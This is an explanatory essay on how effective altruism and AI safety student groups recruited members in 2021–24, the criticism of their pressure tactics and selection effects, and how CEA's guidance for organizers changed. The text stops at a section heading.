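# How effective altruism and AI safety groups changed their recruiting after criticism of pressure tactics

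## Campus and research recruiting before the criticism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then to do it. Outsiders have mostly associated it with careful giving to the global poor. By the early 2020s, much of its money and attention had shifted to AI safety, which is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, linked the two. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them rank AI at or near the top.

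From 2022 onward, student organizers and people who had been put off by effective altruism (EA) and AI safety groups accused them of pressing newcomers towards fixed conclusions and careers. The groups responded by writing new guidance, starting AI safety groups separate from EA, and setting up course-style programmes with a public syllabus, applications and a fixed end. Organizers present these programmes as teaching rather than as joining a group. To reach researchers, the groups turned to working machine learning researchers who explain AI risk to colleagues in the field's own technical terms. It is much less clear whether any of this changed what outsiders think of the recruiters, or mainly what the recruiters think of themselves.

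### Whom the groups wanted, and who paid

The groups wanted people who would change careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which trains and supports EA university groups and writes much of their guidance, argued in *The recruitment opportunity* that talented and altruistic people cluster at the top universities, and that university is the last time most people seriously consider many possible careers. The page quotes Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, who called student age "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a slide deck for prospective organizers, describes students as "not locked in". Recruiters saw this openness as an opportunity, but a critic can read the same words as a description of people who are easy to push.

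Established ML researchers were the other audience, and they were much harder to recruit because they already had careers and technical views of their own. CEA's plans for 2021 focused its outreach to new people on students and young professionals and left out recruiting anyone in mid-career or later, so campus recruiting was not designed for these researchers. A survey of the movement's leaders, reproduced in Hawking's (2022) *Bad omens in current community building*, ranked ML expertise only sixth among the talents EA lacked, behind skills that included policy expertise, management and one-to-one social skills. But researchers could form a view of the movement without attending a meeting. *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality*, an essay on the effects of new money, warned that a poor public image might turn exceptionally promising AI researchers away before they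 had tried EA.

Organizers, whom the movement calls "community builders", run local groups and are usually students. Some drew a salary. CEA was already giving grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for local organizing in the academic year 2018–19 (CEA 2018). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the main funder of paid student organizers. It offered undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work in the United States, plus group expenses, which were commonly $2,000 to $40,000. By August 2022, when Bergal and Zabel described the programme, they had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. Open Philanthropy's page for the *University Organizer Fellowship* lists grants totalling about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy later ended stipends for undergraduate organizers.

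Campus groups were better funded than trained. By one employee's informal count, CEA had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff for some 100 groups. The slide deck lists 15 schools in spring 2021 and 65 in fall 2022, and gives 200 as the hope for 2024. The deck may include only groups that received closer support, which would explain why its counts are lower than CEA's 100. With so few staff overseeing the groups, their practices must have varied a good deal, so a complaint about one group is weak evidence about another.

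### A student's path, around 2021–22

A new student usually met the group at a stall, in an introductory talk or through an e-mail. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021) gives the fullest account of what came next. (SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which the same students helped start.) Jeyapragasan advised organizers to "advertise aggressively" with posters, social media pages for first- and second-year students, personal invitations to friends, and messages to every relevant mailing list they could use. Careers attracted students better than donations did. Students signed up for career planning and mentorship, while talk of giving money away raised awkward questions about who has it.

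The next step was the introductory fellowship, a discussion programme of several weeks with set readings and a facilitator. Stanford's first attempt put 15 to 20 fellows in one weekly discussion with catered food. Only one fellow became more involved afterwards, largely because of a friendship with an organizer. Jeyapragasan then cut the groups to two to five fellows per organizer. Attendance and reading improved, and organizers could address individual objections and became friends with the fellows. From then on, five to ten fellows regularly asked to do more after the programme, and one to three per quarter became highly engaged organizers. Smaller groups allow both better teaching and closer friendships, and his figures don't show which of the two led fellows to become more involved.

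After the fellowship, students had a one-to-one conversation, over a meal or on a walk, about what they might do with their lives. Those who stayed moved on to an in-depth fellowship, a "sib-fam" (a small group of newer and older members), a career-planning programme and a place on the organizing team. Organizers also sent promising members to retreats and conferences. In 2021, 850 attendees booked about seven meetings each at EA Global: Reconnect, an event mainly for people already committed, according to *CEA update, Q1 2021*.

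A single retreat strongly influenced Jeyapragasan's own path. He told 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, that he had felt intimidated at early meetings and kept finding reasons to skip them. In 2019 he took another student's place at a CEA retreat for organizers, where he learned that CEA paid people to do this work. Open Philanthropy later recommended $250,000 for him to travel between American campuses, support EA groups and pay their organizers.

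In autumn 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) piloted a training scheme for new groups at seven universities, offering regular calls, a sample semester plan, coaching on stalls and posters, and stipends. *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 Update* (2022) reports that 105 students completed a fellowship, about 15 per campus. Three of the new organizers went on to a winter programme run by Lightcone, which builds infrastructure for the community, and one attended a machine learning training course at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Thirty groups joined the next round of the scheme.

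CEA's virtual programmes had 288 university participants in the last quarter of 2021, and around 30% dropped out. Under a stricter rule that required written work for missed sessions, completion ranged from 20% to 55%. The dropout rate does not show why students left, which could have been because they had exams or because they disliked the people they met.

### The count of highly engaged EAs

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judged whether this work succeeded by counting "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs), people who let EA ideas shape major decisions such as career choice. CEA's update for the third quarter of 2021 gives a fuller definition, in which an HEA is motivated in part by impartial care for others, thinks very carefully about how best to help, and takes significant action, most likely through a career. Before counting someone, CEA interviewed them or looked for strong evidence,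 such as a job at a demanding organization with close ties to the movement.

Groups did not all follow CEA's definition of the term. Jeyapragasan told organizers to maximize the number of members who were both pursuing careers aimed at doing the most good and highly engaged with the EA community. A student who kept her distance from the group could in principle qualify under CEA's definition, but not under Stanford's.

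Funders had good reasons to like the measure, because recruits are easier to count than lives saved in the future, and estimates made each one look enormously valuable. In *The recruitment opportunity*, CEA took a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year, and supposed that its best campus staff would help about ten people a year reach such roles. Even after reducing the result several-fold to account for students who would have found EA anyway, CEA valued each year of an organizer's work at tens of millions of dollars, far more than the cost of an undergraduate's salary and catering.

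CEA more or less conceded that the inputs were guesses. Better evidence came from Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people whose careers it expected to be especially valuable from a longtermist point of view. On average, they had first encountered EA or similar ideas at college age, and they listed local groups among their biggest influences more often than anything else. Bergal and Zabel report that respondents in Open Philanthropy's research gave EA groups only 6–7% of the credit they assigned to all EA-related sources. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of this, or roughly 4–5% of the total. That may still be good value for the money, but Open Philanthropy had chosen the respondents for their promise, so the sample left out almost everyone whom a student group had put off.

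The HEA count has the same problem, because it includes students who join but doesn't account for those who are put off. Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism*, citing CEA's own annual review, reports that Brown University's group went from no highly engaged members to 37 in a year. That figure doesn't measure how the rest of Brown felt. Hawking's complaint in May 2022, that trying to raise the count was driving good people away, is based on this omission. No one had a comparison group either. Readers of CEA's 2021 update suggested randomly assigning some event places among borderline applicants, which would have shown what effect the events had.

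CEA worried about growing too fast because it thought newcomers learned habits such as questioning their own beliefs through years of something like apprenticeship. It therefore limited its target to roughly 40% more highly engaged effective altruists (HEAs) a year. *CEA is growing again* still uses this measure, reporting about 200 HEAs in 2024 and about 275 in 2025 for the groups in CEA's main support scheme.

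### Pressure and ordinary persuasion

Pressure tactics are recruiting methods that influence people through something other than the arguments. Critics repeatedly describe seven kinds. The examples for scripts and retreats are invented, and the rest draw on what organizers described publicly, often in a milder form.

- Scripts. An organizer meets every objection with a rehearsed reply that leads back to the sign-up form.
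- Hidden tracking. An organizer keeps a database of people who showed interest and then dropped off, with reminders to contact them, and does not tell them. Jeyapragasan recommended a database of this sort; the secrecy is what would make it a pressure tactic.
- Social reward. A newcomer finds that agreeing with the group brings a daily lunch table and a set of close friends. Stanford's members ate together by default, and some lived together.
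- Isolation at retreats. A student spends a weekend in a remote house where everybody else already agrees.
- Guilt. An organizer tells a student who prefers another job that failing to do a very good thing is very bad, a principle that many of Stanford's core members applied to themselves.
- Urgency. A recruiter tells students that these could be "the highest impact years of your life", as the slide deck has it, and wants an answer soon.
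- Money. A group offers free dinners and paid trips. *EA culture is special* mentions members at one university showing off how many conferences they had attended for nothing.

Ordinary persuasion gives a person reasons she can check and lets her say no without losing much. By that standard, many of the listed practices are usually harmless, such as buying pizza, which chess clubs also do. A useful test is whether the organizer could explain a practice to the newcomer and still expect it to work. Hidden tracking fails this test. Guilt and urgency are harder to classify because they work in the open and may rest on sincere belief. Telling a student that a danger is close is an argument if the danger is real, but hurrying her decision so that she has no time to examine the claim is pressure, even if the organizer believes it.

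In his post, Jeyapragasan advised organizers to know the counterarguments, seek out friendly disagreement and change their minds. He also advised them to check in repeatedly with people who had drifted away. A group guided by the post could have been mainly open to disagreement or mainly persistent in pursuing people, and only the students it tried to recruit could say which kind they met.

### Reputation and self-image

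Reputation here means what people outside the recruiting groups think of those groups, and measuring it requires asking those outsiders. Self-image means what recruiters believe about their own conduct and its effects, and it shows in what they say and write. *EA culture is special* had already made nearly the same distinction, between "external optics" and "internal optics", and counted both as part of a healthy community.

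If the reforms repaired the groups' reputation, students who declined to join when approached, and ML researchers who had heard of the groups and kept away, should speak better of the recruiters than similar people did before. If the reforms mainly changed how organizers see themselves, organizers should describe their work with more confidence and fewer doubts, while outsiders' opinions stay the same. Much of the available evidence comes from people between these two groups. The CEA pilot earned a net promoter score of +75 (the share of keen recommenders minus the share of detractors, on a scale from −100 to +100), but it came from organizers rating the help they had received. Students who finish a fellowship are closer to outsiders, but this group excludes those who left in the second week.

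How a group comes across also depends on which outsiders one asks. Jeyapragasan urged groups to consider whether newcomers, especially those who might achieve the most if they joined, saw them as "preachy, out-of-touch, fanatical technocrats". Bergal and Zabel thought that openly explaining unusual spending had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to their goals. A group could improve its standing with that small audience and still put off everyone else on campus.

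Two events in November 2022 complicate any comparison over time. The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's most prominent donors, could have lowered opinion of EA regardless of how well its student groups behaved. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT could have made AI safety groups seem more sensible to people who had never noticed a change in their recruiting.

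## What organizers and people who stayed away reported

In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, Hawking explained why four friends had stayed out of effective altruism. One had gone to an introductory talk, liked the idea, and then entered a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. She often asks what an effective altruist would do when she faces a big ethical question. But the talk, and what she had heard about the movement, left her feeling that she couldn't join partway, so she stayed out. A second friend took the introductory fellowship at another university. In the first session, the organizers laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When he disputed some of the claims, they thanked him but had no satisfying reply, and they went on to build on those claims without returning to his objections.

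The other two friends had much less contact with any group. One works on Bayesian statistics, calls EA a cult, and has never attended an event as far as Hawking knows. The second works on a present-day problem that effective altruists also care about. She lives in a city with many of them but has never come across an event in her area, so if anything, her group neglected her.

Hawking's story is similar to the statistician's. The local group advertised walks with a committee member who would talk about EA and give career advice, which reminded Hawking of how student religious societies recruit. Hawking decided against EA after other students said it wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. Older effective altruists, who reasoned well and never tried to convert anyone, eventually changed Hawking's mind. Only two of these five people had attended anything a group ran, so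 better facilitators would have made no difference to the other three.

### The word "cult"

When asked about EA, mathematicians at Hawking's university called it a cult or something close to one. In the comments, a long-standing Cambridge organizer reported that at that year's freshers' fair, staff at a stall just past the EA one overheard about ten groups of three people saying that EA was a cult. Some 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, so 1–1.5% of them were in those groups. The true share who said or heard this was probably higher, since the staff could have heard only a fraction of the conversations.

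Another commenter didn't want to learn much from "a few sarcastic teenagers" and preferred the views of capable people who had thought hard about EA and turned it down. The Cambridge organizer replied that these were students at a leading university for science, that many of them seemed to have come across EA before that day, and that more conscientious students would also hear their remarks.

The complaint is also older than the recruiting methods of 2022. The person who started Yale's group in 2014 wrote all its messages without help from the wider movement, yet often met people who suspected that EA was after their money. In 2018 someone told EA London that its free books reminded them of free Bibles. A group that drops its scripts may therefore keep hearing the complaint. One commenter under Hawking's post expected complaints to multiply as EA became better known, even if the average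 impression stayed the same or improved a little. If that is right, the number of complaints is a poor measure of reputation.

A data scientist in her thirties who had just signed up for an online introductory programme was bothered by the focus on students, which she said can look "a bit predatory". She also sensed that everyone had read the same books and reached the same views, which felt to her "a little like indoctrination", though she didn't immediately think of a cult. She suspected that people who blame the free books or the giving pledge are citing a convenient reason and are really put off by the uniformity. If she is right, lending the books instead of giving them away, as a Boston group does, won't help much.

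Some of the unease may be justified. One reply to Hawking said newcomers are creeped out because they infer that people who put so much into them must want a lot in return. The commenter added, "They're basically correct about that!" and doubted that EA could be honest about its aims without alienating anyone.

### Scripts, notes and the wish to convert

Hawking's most concrete objections were to organizers who introduced EA by reading from prepared scripts, and to committee members who recorded details of a conversation in a contact database without asking. Many of them didn't find this odd. A friend of Hawking's said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech somebody else had written, even if its beliefs seemed harmless.

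One commenter asked to see such a script. Another pointed to a ready-made talk published by the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, and to a suggested script on a resource site for EA groups. Organizers were encouraged to adapt both. Two commenters said they had imagined a sales pitch in a private conversation. One of them saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, which a national climate campaign might also give its local chapters. Someone else replied that the scripts also covered small-group discussions, where reading out a prepared answer is harder to defend.

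An organizer with about five years' experience outside EA, including recruiting for a sorority, thought that scripts and databases were ordinary tools that EA groups used badly. This organizer's group deals with sensitive subjects, and its members ask newcomers whether they mind some notes being taken so that others in the chapter can get in touch. Asking takes one sentence and means the notes aren't taken in secret. Hawking proposed a broader rule that organizers should avoid any practice many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and should check with a few friends outside EA before starting anything new.

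Hawking also described a general habit of persuading people when explaining would be enough. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them. The admission is uncomfortable, but the case is hypothetical and the account is secondhand, from one unnamed person. A former president of Columbia University's EA group later gave a better example from his own experience. He ran a retreat for new members from four universities and thought the atmosphere was good, but he went home feeling that he had failed because none of them had come to take EA seriously, even though he knew that convincing them wasn't supposed to be the goal.

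### A fellowship and two retreats

The former president, whom commenters call Dave, published his account in August 2023 as *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. As a first-year student, he heard that the group was a cult and was intrigued. He took its introductory fellowship in the spring and loved it. Three months after getting involved, he was in San Francisco for an EA Global conference and then a retreat for longtermist organizers. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference.

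At the retreat he felt lost. People talked about ideas that were new to him, and he nodded and sometimes said they made sense. After each conversation he told himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he spoke to thought AI safety was the most important problem, and by the end he called himself a longtermist and put AI safety first. He says he needed several months "to sober up".

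*University EA Groups Need Fixing* explains the effect roughly as follows. A newcomer in an unfamiliar place is reluctant to disagree with her hosts. For five days, confident people make claims about subjects she knows little about, and she has no time to look up the counterarguments because the retreat is meant for talking to people. So she trusts them by default. She can check the claims when she gets home, but she starts with an unusually strong belief that those clever people were right.

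A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, found this plausible. The workshops had deliberately used the same intensity to make people open to changing their minds, but in the commenter's experience, staff taught only methods of thinking and never pushed a conclusion about AI. Another commenter said Dave's description of retreats matched their own experience "almost disconcertingly". In a reply, CEA's head of university groups defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions.

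Dave's first retreat made him a believer in AI safety, but the second, which he ran himself, persuaded nobody. He doesn't remark on the contrast, but his own guests were all new to EA, while at the first retreat he was a newcomer among people who mostly agreed with one another already. If that difference explains the results, who attends a retreat matters more than its remote location, but two retreats are too few to tell.

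He admits that his account of the eight-week fellowship is a caricature, but he thinks it is close to accurate when the facilitator is new and excited.

1. Your money and time can change the world.
2. Some charities are far better than others.
3. Animals deserve empathy too.
4. The world might end, and this matters more than the first three weeks.
5. Future people count, and anyone who finds that strange should take ideas more seriously.
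6. AI could kill everyone, so you should work on it.
7. Tell us what you think, after which the facilitator spends several minutes defending EA against any criticism.
8. Go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* argues that the order of the weekly topics affects who is left at the end. Students who liked the material on charity and animals but rejected the later weeks may wrongly conclude that EA has no place for them. A new organizer agreed in the comments, recalling a six-week fellowship with only one week on longtermism and saying that more of it at the start might have scared them off. Another organizer disagreed and wanted to keep the AI material, because students would soon see AI jobs on EA job boards and wonder why nobody had mentioned them. This organizer's group had made the AI career readings optional and kept the rest.

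At the retreat and at later events, people approved when Dave said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why. But when he began to have doubts, he had to justify them. Several commenters had the opposite experience with senior effective altruists, who took them less seriously if they agreed for sloppy reasons or, in one case in the San Francisco Bay Area, pressed for an explanation and raised counterarguments. One commenter thought both accounts were accurate but described different settings, since other students and group leaders let sloppy agreement pass in casual conversation. If so, newcomers are least likely to face hard questions in campus groups, where most of them are.

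A former organizer at another university reported an "almost identical experience". They had helped restart a club, then left because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of these problems and suggested that the title should have been "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". But Waterloo's group ran no introductory fellowships, paid nobody, and spent its time on projects such as a cheap air purifier. It lacked most of what Dave blamed, so the organizer's good experience fits his explanation and the view that Columbia was unusual about equally well.

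The two main critiques are not fully independent. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* lists Hawking's post among the criticisms Dave reread while he was changing his mind. He may have recognized his own experience in the post or learned from it how to describe that experience.

### Pay

Dave calls his pay "an outrageous amount of money" but gives no figure. Open Philanthropy's full-time rates for American undergraduates work out to $22.50 to $40 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Most of the organizers it funded worked 15 hours a week or less and were paid in proportion. A commenter from Haverford College, a small American college, remembered only one paid club there, an environmental committee whose leaders earned $9 to $10 an hour.

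*University EA Groups Need Fixing* argues that paying organizers achieved little. Most organizers Dave knew came from wealthy families, and being paid didn't make him take the role more seriously. He wanted pay to depend on need or else drop to something like $15 an hour, a figure he admits was offhand. But another student organizer at least doubled their time on the group after getting funding, and stopped feeling guilty about it. Both accounts can be right, since a stipend frees up time for students who would otherwise need a job, but mostly just gives rich students more money.

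Pay may also affect what organizers believe. One commenter suggested that an organizer who expects better funding for promoting AI safety will start to emphasize it, and may then come to sincerely believe in it to avoid the discomfort of saying one thing and thinking another. The former organizer who had left the other club felt "quite certain" that pretending to put AI safety first would bring in CEA money, but refused to do it. Because this person never tried, the remark is much better evidence of how the funding looked to a student than of how CEA made its decisions.

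### Who is left in the group

Hawking was more worried about groups becoming uniform through selection than through pressure, and imagined two students at their first fellowship session. Alice has argued with communists, the far right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and she expects people with a new worldview to have arguments that she can't answer on the spot. She withholds judgement and questions some assumptions. The facilitators thank her and carry on, and she is unimpressed. Bob arrived at university without much direction and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him, and he isn't sure how he would find out if they were wrong.

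An organizer who believes that success means ten more highly engaged EAs has good reason to spend the evening with Bob, and in any single case this may be the right choice. But Alice is more likely to be good at working out what matters and setting priorities, one of the abilities that the movement's leaders said they lacked most, because people who are good at this tend to pick holes in arguments. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

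Hawking gives no figures for this, so the following numbers are invented. If 50 sceptical and 50 agreeable newcomers come to a group in its first year, and it keeps 10% of the sceptics and 40% of the agreeable ones, it ends up with 5 sceptics and 20 agreeable members. The group is then 80% agreeable, although the newcomers were evenly split and nobody changed anyone's mind.

The new organizers are drawn from this group, and what happens next depends on how they affect the following year's intake. They might make no difference. They might put off more sceptics, so that the percentage of sceptics who stay falls in proportion to the sceptics' share of the organizers, to 10% when half the organizers are sceptics and 4% when a fifth are. Or they might recruit mainly through friends, so that each year's 100 newcomers have the same mix as the group that invites them. The table counts only each year's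 new members, with the agreeable share in brackets.

| Year | Organizers make no difference | Organizers put off sceptics | Organizers recruit people like themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 (80%) | 25 (80%) | 25 (80%) |
| 2 | 25 (80%) | 22 (91%) | 34 (94%) |
| 3 | 25 (80%) | 21 (96%) | 38 (98%) |

In the first case the group is lopsided but does not become more so. For the effect to build up over time, as Hawking fears, something else would have to happen too, such as organizers shaping the next intake. The third case should worry a funder most, because the number of recruits rises by half while the sceptics almost disappear. Anyone who judged the group by its count of highly engaged EAs would think it had succeeded steadily for three years.

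Some organizers were recent recruits. Dave became president shortly after his first retreat. CEA asked new groups in its training scheme to have at least one organizer who had spent 25 hours with EA ideas, and a CEA staff member told Hawking's readers that some very good organizers had come straight from an introductory fellowship. Fast growth makes inexperience more common. Hawking points out that if EA doubled every year, half its members would always have less than a year's experience. Even at the 40% annual growth that CEA aimed for, newcomers would make up 29% of the membership, assuming nobody left.

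A university organizer who had also assessed grant applications described a related problem in which groups mostly recruit recruiters. New members start by promoting EA because the people who brought them in were doing the same, and to other students this can look like a Ponzi scheme. The organizer estimated that more than 60% of organizers spent over 70–80% of their EA time on promotion and routine administration, and wanted most of them to spend less than half. The estimate came from informal conversations and five-minute guesses, and it probably overstates pure advertising because it counted running fellowships as promotion. Readers also pointed out that a new group with two members has to advertise to survive.

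*University EA Groups Need Fixing* gives the clearest example of unequal follow-up. In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, Dave asked his five participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though the two who chose AI safety had no background in AI. He spent his time urging those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three. If the two he pursued had been the only ones to stay, the share of the group choosing AI safety would have risen from 40% to 100%.

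The commenters had a stronger argument than Dave, who took the two answers as a sign of poor reasoning. Two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. Nobody expects a student to study climate science before calling climate change the most important problem, and a fairer test would be whether the two could explain their choice in their own words. But none of these objections applies to what Dave did afterwards, which is the part relevant to selection.

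He also suspected that he was overrating the influence of facilitators. He thought that most people who become highly engaged arrive with a worldview close to EA's, and that a persuasive facilitator adds only a little. This counts against the idea that fellowships talk students into AI safety. It doesn't weaken the selection argument, and may strengthen it, because selection works best when people have already made up their minds.

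### Replies to the selection argument

Hawking called the story of Alice and Bob speculative. One reader made the same point by proposing "Cindy", an independent-minded sceptic who is drawn to EA, and "Dennis", an aimless believer who wanders off to another stall. Either pair is possible, and choosing between them would require recording newcomers' attitudes in the first week and checking who was still there a year later. None of the organizers in these discussions had done this.

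A former organizer who had seen EA organizations discuss more than 100 candidates for jobs and grants was confident that leaders already valued good reasoning above almost everything else. The former organizer said that agreement with EA was usually treated as a basic requirement, and that discussions focused on how the person thought. Another reader had found this less true of people hired to run groups, where friendliness, productivity and familiarity with EA seemed to matter more, though this reader knew of only about five cases. The former organizer partly agreed, saying that the most enthusiastic and sociable people might be the ones who want such jobs. So leaders may well value good reasoning when they hire while campus groups lose good reasoners several years earlier.

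Others doubted that student groups were pursuing the count. One reader who knew organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and other American universities said they talked about good research, good jobs and promising projects. James, from the Global Challenges Project, found that most groups were small and too chaotic to optimize for anything. He thought organizers with a few spare hours a week talk to people who already agree because it's easier. The result is the same as in Hawking's model, but it has a different cause and needs a different remedy. Abolishing the count would do little for a tired organizer, but more help or fewer events might leave time for Alice.

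Another reader replied that Alice's facilitators had been unpersuasive rather than too zealous. This reader thought curious people don't mind someone trying to convince them, as long as their objections get answers. The point has some merit, and a former facilitator in the same discussion admitted worrying that they had been the sort who never went back to a disputed assumption. But the friend who took the fellowship also felt that the organizers had invited him to make his own choice while pushing him towards theirs, and a better answer might only have made the push more effective.

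### Leaving, and never reporting back

Some members find it hard to leave. A community builder worried about people who discover EA at university or even at school and then spend their whole careers inside it. The danger is greatest around graduation, when students have little money or experience and a ready-made plan is attractive. The worry is about a student whose friends, housemates and job all come from EA, and who feels that only work at an EA-labeled organization counts. The community builder did not know how often this happened, and noted that other professions can absorb young people in much the same way. An older member once told a student that the movement's collapse would be inconvenient but not a disaster, since the principles mattered more, and the student was visibly offended.

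Dave left on friendly terms and planned to keep seeing the other Columbia organizers. Someone with fewer friends outside the group may find it easier to stay quiet than to leave. Another of Dave's readers had met a newcomer who felt that they "should" put AI safety first. When asked what they cared about most, the newcomer said, with some embarrassment, that it was mental health. A questionnaire at the end of that person's fellowship could easily have counted them as prioritizing AI safety.

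People who were put off are even harder to hear from. Hawking notes that a student who walks out of an introductory talk has no obligation to explain why, and if organizers ask, she'll probably give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest. Organizers never learn about the people who stay away because of the reputation. Hawking's suggestions included asking fellows who had dropped out for their opinions in exchange for pizza. The people who write long posts on an EA forum are mostly those who still care about EA. Hawking had friends in the movement, Dave had led a group, and the data scientist had a partner who was committed to it.

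Their testimony is good evidence that these things happen. Dave's account of whom he followed up with reflects badly on him, which makes it more credible, and other organizers' firsthand reports agree with it on the main points. But the testimony doesn't show how many groups behaved this way or what share of newcomers left because of it. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, complained that effective altruists confuse their friends' opinions of EA with everyone's, and said the organization was working on surveys.

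The posts reached recruiters. One organizer promised to take more care to answer critics to their satisfaction, and a reader knew of a recruiting effort whose organizers cited Hawking's post internally as a description of what to avoid. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, replied to Dave that AI safety should have its own movement. Far fewer newcomers reported on whether anything had improved. One person with a background like the data scientist's commented on Hawking's post two and a half years after it appeared, about six months after first meeting the community. The commenter still found the uniform opinions, the focus on students and the emphasis on AI safety familiar.

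## What the written guidance for university groups changed

On 29 July 2022, eleven weeks after Hawking's post, CEA published the advice it was giving to new student organizers. McCurdy's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* lists Hawking's post in a footnote as one of five that had influenced the team or prompted it to publish. The team gave this advice at the opening session of the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), its training scheme for new groups. Much of the wording came from a presentation by the Global Challenges Project. Hawking's readers had cited that project's ready-made introductory talk as an example of a script. CEA had therefore read the criticism, but the footnote doesn't show how much of the advice CEA rewrote in response.

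McCurdy told new organizers to admit what they didn't know and to describe their own beliefs, not an EA canon. "You are not a teacher. You are a fellow explorer," she wrote. She thought a bare "I don't know" would disappoint people, so she offered a model reply in which the organizer calls the question interesting, admits to being unsure, and suggests looking for an answer on the EA Forum. That would have been better for Hawking's friend than the response he got from his facilitators, who thanked him and moved on. But it is still a prepared reply, and it sends the doubter to the movement's own writing. One reader thought organizers were already too humble. This reader said newcomers who ask "what about X?" often just want to know the EA view of X, and there is often a clear answer.

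McCurdy told organizers that their role was to help talented people, "not to evangelize or persuade". She also advised against using guilt, although a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer that relied heavily on guilt had brought her into EA. She objected that guilt generally works badly as outreach, which is a weaker complaint than that it's unfair to the listener. She also asked organizers to accept that some people will leave. If someone stops coming and doesn't respond to a few messages, it is "possibly best" to let them go. McCurdy explicitly warned against sales-funnel tactics, whereas an older, undated article, EA Funds' *A model of an EA group*, had described a group as a funnel that people leave either through "leakage" or as deeply engaged members with high-impact careers.

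But CEA also had every group in the scheme read Jeyapragasan's account of Stanford, which described aggressive advertising and a database of people who had dropped off. McCurdy, whose own advice was mostly about keeping a group from going badly, recommended the account as a guide to making a group great. An organizer who took both texts seriously could have justified almost any amount of outreach.

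### Who gets the organizer's time

After a broad push at the start of term, organizers were to concentrate on the few members most likely to act on EA ideas. These members would get many one-to-one conversations and their own events, such as a session for applying to 80,000 Hours for career advice. McCurdy reasoned that someone who carefully chooses a career for its impact will probably do orders of magnitude more good than someone who only redirects some donations, so she advised organizers to try to divide their time "proportionately to impact".

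Taken literally, the rule is extreme. Suppose an organizer has ten hours a week for ten members, and expects one of them to do a hundred times as much good as each of the others. That member gets nine hours and ten minutes, and the other nine get about five and a half minutes each. No organizer would follow the rule to the minute, but even following it loosely means spending much more time on the members expected to do the most good.

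The rule is compatible with the ban on selling. An organizer can let doubters go politely and spend the evening with whoever wants to stay, which puts less pressure on any one student than chasing everybody would. But the rule doesn't help with selection, which worried Hawking more. McCurdy's ideal member wants to reason deeply about EA ideas and is willing to take significant action on them. Hawking's two imaginary newcomers each fit half of this description, since sceptical Alice wants to reason deeply and eager Bob is willing to act. An organizer can easily see Bob's willingness in the first week but may mistake Alice's questions for a lack of interest.

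McCurdy partly guarded against this by telling organizers that the most promising newcomers would probably ask questions nobody had answered yet. But Dave could have sincerely believed he was following this advice when he pursued the two fellows who had named AI safety and ignored the other three.

### Zack, Otis and Enid

In early 2023 the head of CEA's university groups team, who had written the 2022 advice, gave a talk at EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area about how groups go wrong. She used three invented organizers as examples. The text went online only in May 2024.

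Zealous Zack meets Skeptical Serena, who asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action, and whether randomized trials are useful if nobody can. Zack calls this a good point and replies that even twenty-year studies show the work succeeding. Serena objects that no study can measure all the effects, but Zack is already talking to somebody else because he wants to reach as many people as possible. His reply didn't answer her question, since a twenty-year study doesn't measure what happens afterward. Serena doesn't come back, and the group fills up with people like Agreeable Allen and Easily Persuadable Ellie. Even if Serena hears better arguments later, her first impression may make her resist them.

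The head of the team told a story very similar to Hawking's about Alice and Bob. In doing so, the head accepted the part of the criticism that is harder to fix, that a group can lose its best critics without putting much pressure on anyone.

Overly Open Otis has the opposite problem. When a member with personal experience of an issue wants the group to spend time on it, Otis agrees, because people in EA disagree about lots of things. The speaker thought this took time away from causes where the same effort might do far more good. She also thought it confused outsiders, who would see a group that talks about effectiveness but works on whatever its members feel attached to.

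Exclusionary Enid hears a member say he'd like to work on conflict between great powers, and tells him that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone. He thinks such a war could make other existential risks more likely, but doesn't say so. Enid privately decides that he can't reason well, because he hasn't reached the same conclusion as the people she considers smart. Dave described much the same deference a few months later, so CEA knew about the problem before he published.

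Zack and Enid can improve by listening better, without changing what their groups work on. Otis is a harder case, because the warning about him limits how open a group may be. An organizer anxious not to be like Otis may not make things any easier for a newcomer like the one who was embarrassed to care most about mental health.

The speaker based all this on anecdotes from almost seven years around university groups, and she wished she had better data. Like Hawking, she noted that people rarely tell a group that it has put them off. In her ideal group, visitors who decide against EA still leave thinking that the organizers were humble and reasonable. A group could check this by asking those visitors, but she suggested that organizers question themselves and talk to mentors, which mostly tells them how the group looks to insiders.

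### The reply to the Columbia post

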